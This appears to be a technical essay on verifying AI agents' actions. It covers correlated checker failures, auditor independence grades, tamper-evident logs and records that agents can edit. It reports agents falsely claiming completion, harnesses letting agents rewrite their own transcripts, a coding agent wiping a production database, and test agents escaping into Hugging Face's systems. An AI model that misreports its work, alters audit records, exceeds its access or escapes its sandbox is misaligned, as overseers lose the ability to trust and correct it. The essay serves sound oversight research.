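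Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. About 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students apparently hadn't copied from their classmates, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One such fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

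Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond this one problem, and their programs were short, at most 1,004 lines. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same problem to coding agents. They combined 23 models, spread over five harnesses, with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance test. These programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115 or so. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in programs in all three languages and from several vendors' models.

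Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. About 68% of all possible groups never failed. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which voting couldn't correct.

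### Hard inputs

Programs can fail together without any shared code, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown. They start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

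P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that every program handles the same 90% of inputs correctly, while half of all programs fail on each of the other 10%. An average program then fails on 5% of inputs. If two programmers never spoke to each other and their programs' failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.25% of inputs. Even without any contact between the programmers, the true figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times as high.

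For a refund agent, the hard inputs probably include lost replies, amounts in pence and customers with the same name. If the tool takes amounts in pence but its schema doesn't specify the unit, the model may send 40 for a £40 refund. The engineer who writes the checker may expect 40 for the same reason, and the checker would then miss the error.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed this research in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that separately developed versions improve reliability, but that there was no agreement on how much. Since nobody can safely assume the versions are independent, someone has to estimate how dependent they are, which is difficult.

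### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.04 if the misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 0.12 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 0.20 at *ρ* = 1. In the last case, the second checker adds nothing. If the checkers have different miss rates *p_A* and *p_B*, the formula becomes

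P(both miss) = *p_A* *p_B* + *ρ* √(*p_A*(1 − *p_A*) *p_B*(1 − *p_B*))

A mediocre checker can be worth having if its mistakes differ from those of the person it assists. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this argument to criticize a laboratory-safety benchmark that treats models with less than 70% accuracy as unsafe. If a person notices 80% of hazards and a model independently notices 70%, the two together miss 6%, compared with 20% for the person alone.

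That calculation assumes independence. With a correlation of 0.5, the second formula gives about 15%, a much smaller improvement. Radpour recognizes this problem and considers it most dangerous when people defer uncritically to the model, because they then miss whatever it misses. But Radpour also cites some evidence of a benefit from clinical research, in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

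Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience. That may be reasonable when a missed fault could cause a laboratory explosion, but it is less so for someone who checks thousands of agent records, most of them sound, and has to investigate every alert.

For *n* checkers with the same correlation between every pair, there is a simple formula for the effective number of independent checkers:

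*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The average verdict of *n* correlated checkers varies as much as the average of *n*_eff independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, five checkers are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more checkers can never raise that number above 2.

This formula doesn't determine how often all the checkers miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate two cases in which each of nine checkers misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44. All nine miss 4.64% of faults if certain faults defeat every checker, but only 0.94% if difficulty varies gradually from fault to fault. Telling the two cases apart requires testing at least three checkers on the same faults, because data on pairs of checkers look the same in both.

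### Correlated judges and useful critics

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

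9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the effective number of independent judges was 2.35 and 2.48, and the best single model beat the majority vote.

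People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings. Even so, agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time, and the models that Dai and colleagues tested already overrated their evidence.

A second model can do much better if it collects its own evidence. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a critic that starts with a fresh context and runs its own tests on a coding agent's work. In one case, an agent had written a search pattern that missed dates that came before an IP address. The critic tested a line with a date in that position, and the agent fixed the pattern. Across seven coding models, four versions of this review raised average success on command-line tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points.

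Adding more critics helped less than adding the first. In the version that Zhang and colleagues scaled up, the success rate was 56.8% without a critic, 62.7% with one, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. All the critics used the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so they probably missed many of the same errors. The gains may also have shrunk because the first critic had already found the errors that were easiest to repair.

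The critic still helped agents from its own model family, however. In the same version, the two Qwen agents gained 10.7 and 6.7 points, while the other five gained 4.8 on average. With only three attempts per task, these figures don't show that a related critic is better, but they suggest that running a new test can matter more than using a different model. Kohli's judges couldn't run a new test because they all had only the same two sentences to check.

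### What records commonly share

Records can have different writers and still depend on the same parts. For the refund, the most likely shared parts are these:

| Shared part | How two records could go wrong together |
|---|---|
| Clock | The harness log and the system-call record take the time from the same computer, and both put the refund on the wrong day |
| Host | The disk fills up, and both logs stop |
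| Credentials | Someone steals the password for the log storage and edits both copies |
| Log pipeline | One program collects both logs and drops entries from both when it is overloaded |
| Connector | One piece of software fetches the service log and the balance, and returns only the first page of each |
| Model family | A hidden instruction deceives both the agent and the model that checks it |

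An operator can find most of these shared weaknesses by tracing each record from the event to the checker and listing every program, account and machine on the way. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a checker without a language model can still inherit faults from the connector that supplies its data. They add that the agent and the checker may both follow a specification that contains a mistake, and a software inventory would not reveal it.

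### Grading independence

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading it from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | What tampering the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | None; the evidence is the agent's own report |
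| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting; the model version differs | Changes by the agent, but not by the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Later changes by the provider, because outsiders witness the signed log |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained model and no data path | Invention by the provider, because special hardware certifies which code produced the record |

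An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator-appointed auditor would get 3 for control, but the audit would still get 0 overall if that auditor used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's own report. If a company doesn't disclose which components its agent uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

The argument for counting the weakest grade is that an attacker needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign a false opinion, one with the same model can overlook the same fault, and one with altered evidence can reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. If the grades were averaged, two good ones would hide the weak one.

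### The calculation behind 5.9%

To estimate what shared components cost, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow the beta factor from reliability engineering. In their model, the shared components cause both the agent and the auditor to miss a fault with probability *γ*. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The total miss rate *p* and the beta factor *β* are then

*p* = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*

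*β* = *γ* / *p*

The beta factor is the share of a checker's misses that have a common cause.

They apply this to an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. In the conventional internal audit they describe, a team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family and uses the provider's logs. They assume a miss rate of 10% and a beta factor of 0.90. They also assume that the team reports 60% of the faults the second agent finds. The result follows in four steps:

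1. *γ* is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, which makes *q* about 0.011.
2. Both agents miss a fault with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 0.0901.
3. The first agent misses 10% of faults, so the second catches 1 − 0.0901/0.10, or 9.9%, of those.
4. The team reports 60% of these, which is 5.9%.

The 5.9% therefore comes from assumed values, not from measurements of any audit. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% with other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible. It also excludes faults that the human team finds by itself.

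The figure applies to a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and to a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The model gives zero for an operator who rewrites the log and for an auditing agent that secretly cooperates with the agent it audits. It assumes that only tamper-evident records can reveal these last two faults, so a conventional audit with the provider's ordinary logs finds neither, whatever the beta factor and the reporting rate.

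There is a little evidence about realistic beta factors. Ghanem and Al-Bander interpret Kohli's panel as equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which in their model implies a beta factor of at most 0.46 for models from different vendors. The safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. The comparison is rough because Kohli's models classified sentences rather than auditing anything, but it gives little reason to assume that models from different vendors are independent.

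The model also falls short when the auditor and the agent share no components. It treats their misses as independent, but the 27 students' programs shared no code and still failed together. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this limit.

The weakest-grade rule can also rank audits in the wrong order, even by the model's own figures. An audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2 finds and reports 45.8% of faults of the kind it handles worst. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets a lower overall grade but finds and reports 51.6%. The three separate grades are more useful than the single one, since an operator can use them to see what to improve.

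### A sound record of part of an event

A record with a good evidence grade may still not cover the whole event. Suppose a program downloads a long document, stops at its size limit and signs a hash of what it received. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the record, but the record is evidence only about the first part of the document.

In an October 2026 response to the audit proposal, Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn reported real cases of this. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the company keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings of them might have been incomplete. For 74 of the 82, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit.

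A second reading through the same program would stop at the same point, so the two copies could agree perfectly while both lacked the end of the document. Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted Hillier's remedy, which is to attach a declared scope to every record that an audit's conclusion depends on. It states three things:

- whether the observation finished
- which set of events or items it came from
- what the recorder left out, and why

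An auditor may use a record with no declared scope only to draw conclusions about what it contains. The audit report gives the share of records that have a declared scope separately from the three grades.

For the refund, a checker might download the first 100 entries of the day's balance and find one payment of 40 pounds to the customer. This shows that the payment left the shop's balance, but it doesn't rule out a second payment to the same customer in entry 101.

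## Actions that leave no physical signal to compare

Some faults leave no record to compare. If an agent should have warned a customer about a delay and didn't, no system has an entry for the missing warning. This differs from a case where a checker has only the first 100 entries of a balance, because someone can still fetch the rest.

Water that flows into a tank must raise the level or flow out again, so physics links the tank's flow and level readings. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists timing and physical dynamics among the features that distinguish plants, vehicles and power grids from pure IT systems. No physical law connects a refund's status with the shop's balance. The two agree because the payments service's code updates both, and a bug could update one without the other.

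Software also writes all of these records. A water gauge can fail too, and its reading usually passes through a computer, but editing a log doesn't change the water level itself.

The limit comes down to one condition. Let *R*(*h*) be all the records that a history *h* leaves, whoever wrote them. A checker can be certain that a history *f* is faulty only if

*R*(*f*) ≠ *R*(*g*) for every fault-free history *g*

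Zhao's two months of emails with identical logs do not meet this condition. In a plant, physics makes many faults change some reading, but in software *R* contains only what someone built a program to record, and the only dependable relations between its entries are those someone designed.

### The best second record for each kind of action

| Action | Best second record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
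| Changing a file or database that the checker can read | The new state, read through separate access | Whether the user wanted this change |
| Changing someone else's system | That system's own log, or a receipt signed by its operator | Errors in that system's own records |
| Reading data | The access log at the source | What the agent did with the data |
| Sending words to a person | The delivery log, then a reply from the recipient | Whether the recipient understood the message correctly |
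| Failing to act | A list of the actions that were due, and a complete log of those that happened | Whether the list left something out |
| Giving a judgment or an answer | A log of what the agent looked up first, or a second answer from separate evidence | Whether the judgment was right |

Files, databases and refunds are the easier cases, because the action changes something and a postcondition can describe the change.

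Reading data normally leaves it unchanged, so inspecting the data afterwards doesn't reveal that an agent read it. A read can still do harm because it may disclose sensitive information to the model, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. An access log can show that the agent opened a customer's file at 10:02, but not whether it used the customer's address for a refund, repeated it to another customer or ignored it.

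When an agent sends an email, the delivery log shows that the mail server accepted the text and which address it was for. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly chooses the email tool but writes to the wrong Alex. The log would record a normal delivery. If an email tells a customer that a pending refund has arrived, the harm is the customer's false belief, which no program can look up.

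Failures to act are hard to detect because even a complete log of what happened can give no hint of them. In a test case from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks an agent to reduce distractions while the user reads. Agents turn off the background sounds but don't restore them afterwards. A checker can find this omission only if someone has specified that the sounds should be restored.

An agent that investigates and correctly decides not to act leaves the same final state as one that gives up at once, and only their reads differ. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 175 of them, the agent should change nothing but must investigate to know that. Across ten combinations of model and harness, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7%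 to 62.9% of these cases. An access log is good evidence that an agent never looked at the data, though it is weak evidence about how an agent used data it read.

The same idea provides a partial second record for judgments. If a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, an agent can refund the right amount on the right charge without checking that it was a duplicate, and any check of the final state would pass. SafeActBench therefore keeps an "evidence ledger", which lists each fact the agent obtained, where it came from and what it was about. If the agent reads 49.99 dollars from one charge, that doesn't count as evidence about another, even if the amounts match.

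In cases that required a single action, when agents tried to act, they did so before the evidence was complete 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. When agents had all the evidence before acting, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93.2% of the time. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and agents in the three combinations they tested still acted in about half of them.

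The ledger can show that an agent lacked a fact, but not that it relied on a fact it had. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts each action requires, which is feasible for refunds but much less so for open-ended advice.

### No record, no access, or no disagreement

Comparisons fail for three reasons, which need different remedies. The missing warning has no second record to compare against. A shop can start keeping a list of warnings that are due, which will help it detect the next missing one.

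In other cases the record exists but the checker can't get it. The customer's bank has a record of whether the 40 pounds arrived, but the shop can't see the customer's account. The shop needs permission, through a contract, the customer's consent or a court order, and more monitoring on its own side won't replace that.

If an agent misunderstands a request, its action can be wrong even when the checker has a complete set of records and they all agree. Installing another recorder will probably just produce another record that agrees.

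### Agreement on a wrong action

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that have to consult their users, includes the request to "return the shirt I bought last week" when the user has bought several. Suppose the user bought a blue shirt and a white one, and the agent returns the blue one. The model traffic, the harness log and the shop's records all show the same return, and they would be identical whether the user meant the blue shirt or the white one. The condition above therefore fails, and adding more records of the run cannot fix it.

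*GIST-CMTF* (2026) uses the term "wrong-goal execution" for a coherent series of valid tool calls toward an objective the user didn't have. Running several copies of the agent doesn't solve this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that protocols can bring copies into agreement without making them correct.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents guess in this situation. They took 69 routine operations on software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. A program compared the environment's state before and after each run.

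| Among runs in which the agent acted | Target named exactly | Target least clear |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |

With the vaguest instructions, several objects fit the description and an agent could pick the right one only by luck, so acting at all was a mistake. Agents acted about as often when an error would affect a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

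Asking the user would have settled the matter, and some agents did ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% or 44.5% of all runs, depending on the harness, and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking questions explains the difference. The five setups used small or older models with confirmations turned off, so the rates may not hold for current models.

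An agent can guess and still get the correct result. On one shopping task in *EgoUseBench* (2026), four agents put the same candy in the cart, but only one had asked the user which of two options they meant. The final carts don't show which agents guessed.

The fault can lie outside the system, in the user's request, and the fault table for the refund has no column for that. *AgentRx* (2026), which classifies failures in agents' runs, includes a run in which the task called for a black lamp and the shop had several. It classifies the root cause as "Underspecified User Intent" and lists the user as the party that failed.

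### Packets, power and disk writes

One objection is that computing is physical too, so every request leaves some physical trace. A refund request travels as electrical or optical signals, the servers that process it draw power, and a disk changes state.

These traces can expose an invented action, such as a reported upload when the machine sent no data. They are much less useful for telling a right action from a wrong one. An unencrypted request for 4000 pence is two characters longer than one for 40, but the same length as one for 1500. A refund to the wrong customer uses about as much power as one to the right customer. Only someone who knows the format can tell that the bytes on the payments service's disk record a refund, and programmers designed that format too.

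Physics does provide an unplanned cross-check for sound and video recordings. The frequency of mains electricity fluctuates slightly, and the fluctuation can leave a trace in a recording. Hatami and colleagues describe how that trace can help confirm when and where the recording was made. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is far too slow for equipment that has to react within milliseconds, and it can't establish whether the words in the recording are true. Hatami and colleagues also warn that generative models can now produce sensor readings, including thermal images and operators' voices, that pass standard checks for anomalies. Even a check against a physical signal therefore depends on a trustworthy path from the sensor to the checker.

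### Robots that report success in front of a visible failure

Robots should have an advantage here, because their actions change things that a camera can see. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, which controlled simulated robot arms through tools. The 30 tasks included setting up dominoes and finding an egg under a pot. The agents received camera images and had to decide when they were done. A separate program determined from the logged movements whether they had succeeded.

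| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognized from the last images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The judge was GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context, given only the instructions and the last images the agent had received. Codex was using the same model, so its false claims can't all be because it was unable to see the failure. In one episode, Codex mentioned that a domino had fallen but still declared the task complete. Given the same images, the judge concluded that the gap would stop the chain.

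The judge's figures come from 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out one task that neither agent had solved and six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. They excluded those six because the judge rejected many true completions. Playing a tune is a physical action, but the final camera image does not record the music.

Checking each movement did little to reduce false claims of completion. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Such checks can miss a failed task, because every grasp can succeed while a tower ends up in the wrong place. In tests of 60 episodes each, the share of failures that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% without checks to 81.2% when the agent received the results, and to 75.0% when the software also retried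 failed movements. But there were more failures overall with retries. The number of false claims hardly changed, as the percentages work out to 14 without checks, 13 when the agent received the results and 15 with retries.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored the state of a simulated house and the agent's final report independently. Among ten models they examined closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal. The opposite error also occurred. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without reporting success in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal.

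The researchers then told the agents after each action whether an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it rose by 2.3 points, and about half of its episodes still ended in a false report. Most of the models in this study are older than those in RUIBench, but both sets of results suggest that a physical signal prevents false success only if something compares it with the goal.

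The same mistake occurs on ordinary web pages. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that gave a wrong final answer while its current page showed the status "pending".

### Substitutes for a physical signal

A gateway that every action must pass through provides a nearly complete list of actions. If the list is complete, a missing entry is evidence that the agent didn't act. *LogAct* (2026) has agents enter each intended action in a shared log. The system then commits the intention, runs the action and enters the result, so an intention without a result is easy to spot. In one demonstration, a new agent used a crashed agent's logged intentions to find out what remained to be done.

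A gateway adds some delay to every action, and the system stops when the gateway stops. The agent must also have no way to act except through the gateway, which is hard to guarantee if it can run arbitrary commands. A gateway can also record an action without evaluating it. In that demonstration, a default policy committed the new agent's intentions automatically. LogAct can also let voters, including language models, help decide whether to commit an intention.

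People can judge an agent's actions, but Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Zhu and Cai give reasons to expect some: prompts can come too often, be too technical, or appear after the important decision. Having no prompt can be worse. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the hosting platform deleted the data and its backups after a single call, without asking for confirmation.

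Recipients can confirm whether a message arrived, whether they understood it, and whether the money is there, none of which a delivery log can show. Confirming takes their time, and many won't answer. Their silence is hard to interpret, and whether people report an error can depend on whether it benefits them. A customer who is owed 40 pounds and hasn't received it will probably write to the shop, but one who received 80 pounds instead may not.

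Accounting totals are the closest equivalent in software to the tank's law. In double-entry bookkeeping, every payment reduces one account and increases another by the same amount, so the totals must balance. A shop can therefore discover that 40 pounds are missing without knowing which action went wrong. This works only for things that someone can count, and people have to investigate each unexplained difference. A shop could extend the method to messages by checking that the number of refund emails equals the number of refunds. Both checks would still pass if the agent paid the wrong customer or wrote to the wrong Alex.

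A checker can check judgments, answers and reads by repeating them. RUIBench's judge independently answered the question "is the task complete?" and caught most of the false claims. Repeating a step roughly doubles the work and requires the data as it was when the step first ran. An action with outside effects, such as a refund, can't be safely repeated except in a copy of the system. A second run may also repeat the first one's mistake.

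When all records agree, only a stored statement of the user's request can help detect a fault. Before the run, the shop saves the employee's instruction where neither the agent nor the harness can change it, ideally with separate fields for the customer, the payment and the amount. A checker can then compare the tool call with the request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar need to link approvals to their effects, which ordinary event traces don't do.

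The statement has to come from the user. If the agent summarizes the request itself, the summary will repeat any misunderstanding and still match the tool call. When the request fits several objects, the agent should ask which one the user means, and the statement should include the answer. AppWorld-UL also includes tasks where the agent knows what to do but must get confirmation under a stated condition, for example if a price has gone up.

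All this takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Naming the exact target takes little time, and it made the largest difference in Ji and colleagues' experiment. But users can't write down every unstated expectation. In another case from *Implicit Intelligence*, a user wants help with captions during a lecture, and the sound is playing through a separate device with its own caption settings. A user who doesn't know that can't mention it in the request. The employee can also name the wrong customer, and then the statement, the tool call and the payment will all match despite the mistake.

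## What deployed systems record, what it costs, and what incidents have shown

Most companies that use agents will rely on what their harness and monitoring product already record, and few will build a proxy or a separate ledger. Many monitoring products follow OpenTelemetry's conventions.

These conventions define one span for an agent's run and another for a tool's execution. In their 2025 versions, a tool span could include the tool's name and a call identifier, but developers had to turn on recording of the arguments and result. With the default settings, a trace of the refund could show that the refund tool ran for 300 milliseconds but not whether the amount was 40 or 4000. OpenTelemetry labeled the conventions "Development", so field names could still change, and a checker that searched for an old name would then find nothing. The conventions don't specify which component writes a span,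 but it is usually the harness.

### Missing actions and missing fields

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose separate measures for these two kinds of gap:

- **Action coverage** is the share of relevant actions that have an entry in the record.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the necessary fields that the record contains, averaged over the actions that have an entry.

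Suppose a refund run has four relevant actions: an order lookup, a refund request that times out, a retry and an email. If the log leaves out the retry, action coverage is 3/4. If an auditor needs the tool's name, arguments, result and time to reconstruct an action, but every entry has only the name and time, record fidelity is 1/2.

Calculating action coverage requires the true number of actions, which can't be determined from the log alone. Counting only the three logged actions would give a coverage of 100%. Checking the payments service's log, which has both refund requests, would correct the count. Record fidelity measures only whether a field is present, so an invented result counts as much as a real one.

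A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a shop requires a person to approve refunds above 30 pounds but its records have no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether any of those refunds were approved, however many the log contains.

Nian and colleagues don't report either measure for a real system. Their less direct evidence is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings, most of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but security weaknesses don't show that log entries are missing, and only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner classified 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw as probable false alarms.

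Only two of the approaches in their survey of earlier work protect records against unnoticed changes. Similarly, Dai and colleagues audited 16 frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check.

### Transcripts that an agent can edit

Command-line coding agents usually save a transcript of each session on the user's computer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI protect this file from the agent. For this test, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the results show what each harness allows but not how often a model would make such calls.

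With permission checks turned off, Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent's tools rewrite the transcript. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because a general filter on shell commands happened to catch it. When a session resumed, all three programs loaded a forged transcript entry as a message from the user, in eight out of eight runs each. A false entry can therefore mislead both an auditor and the agent in its next session.

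A program that copies the transcript to another machine as the harness writes it, like the one Dai and colleagues used, would expose such a change, but not an entry that was wrong from the start. In all five runs of another test, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task returned "success" and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The operating system's process list was enough to reveal the error.

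### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

EU lawmakers have postponed these obligations until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group. Article 12 also doesn't require a separate system to record the actions, so a harness that logs its own actions can comply.

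US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the standards agency NIST. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that one control calls for protecting audit records from unauthorized changes and deletion. An optional addition calls for storing the records on a physically separate system. This protects old entries if someone takes over the audited machine, but the audited program may still write every entry. NIST's COSAiS project is adapting the catalog to AI systems, including agents.

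*Agent Action Receipts* and the similar drafts it lists are proposals to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Adopting one is voluntary, so an operator can currently follow all these rules using only records that its own harness wrote.

### Delays, lost entries and storage

Recording a tool call takes little time. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, their research group's program, which checks each call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay. In most tests, recording system calls slows a run by no more than a few percent.

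Keeping a log complete under load is harder. The ledger in *Separation of Duties* recorded every step when actions came one at a time, but lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. An ordinary test with one agent would have missed the problem. Adding a file lock, which makes the writers take turns, reduced the losses to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

Searching the ledger also became slow as it grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds because the program read the file from the beginning. Reading from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds, although finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. The program skipped damaged lines without warning, so it needed a separate check to count them. All these figures come from a single computer. A database would probably handle the load better than a shared text file.

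There are fewer measurements of storage. Dai and colleagues' ledger was larger than the records it checked, mostly because of repeated copies. Signed receipts are much smaller, and a million of Figuera's would fit in half a gigabyte.

### Private data in more places

Each additional record of the refund may contain another copy of the customer's name, address and purchase. Transcripts can also retain material unintentionally. In Li and colleagues' tests, web content that an agent had fetched remained in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Deleting a note that an agent had saved left its text in the transcript. When the researchers asked agents to read a secret such as a password or key from another program, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. A log of tool outputs would then contain the secret too.

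Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires. They suggest redaction, encryption and hashes but don't test how useful the records remain afterwards. Redaction clearly prevents some checks. If a shop removes the recipient from its email log, for example, nobody can use that log to check whether the agent wrote to the right customer.

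A checker can still compare two records if the address is replaced with a hash. But anyone with a list of customers' addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the people who read the logs don't have the key. Both writers need the key so that their hashes match. Hash chains make deletion harder, since removing an entry breaks the chain. An operator can keep the personal details in a separate file and put only their keyed hash in the chain, then delete the details without breaking the chain.

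These costs are a good reason to reserve the strongest records for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. For the refund, the shop might collect independent records of the payment and the email but keep the order lookup only in the ordinary log. Nobody knows in advance which actions will matter, so it is sensible to also keep a cheap log of everything for a short time.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

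In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* adds the contacts between the companies, and an analysis of Hugging Face's account by the writer Dubach gives the date Hugging Face cut off access.

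| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue | |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that an internal software server has been compromised | |
| July 11–13 | | Agents enter production systems; the company cuts off access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Staff contact Hugging Face about the attack, unaware of their own agents' role | The company announces an attack by AI agents |
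| July 19 | Staff detect suspicious internal activity | |
| July 20 | Staff ask for help in revoking credentials they have found, and make the connection | The company replies that it has already revoked them |

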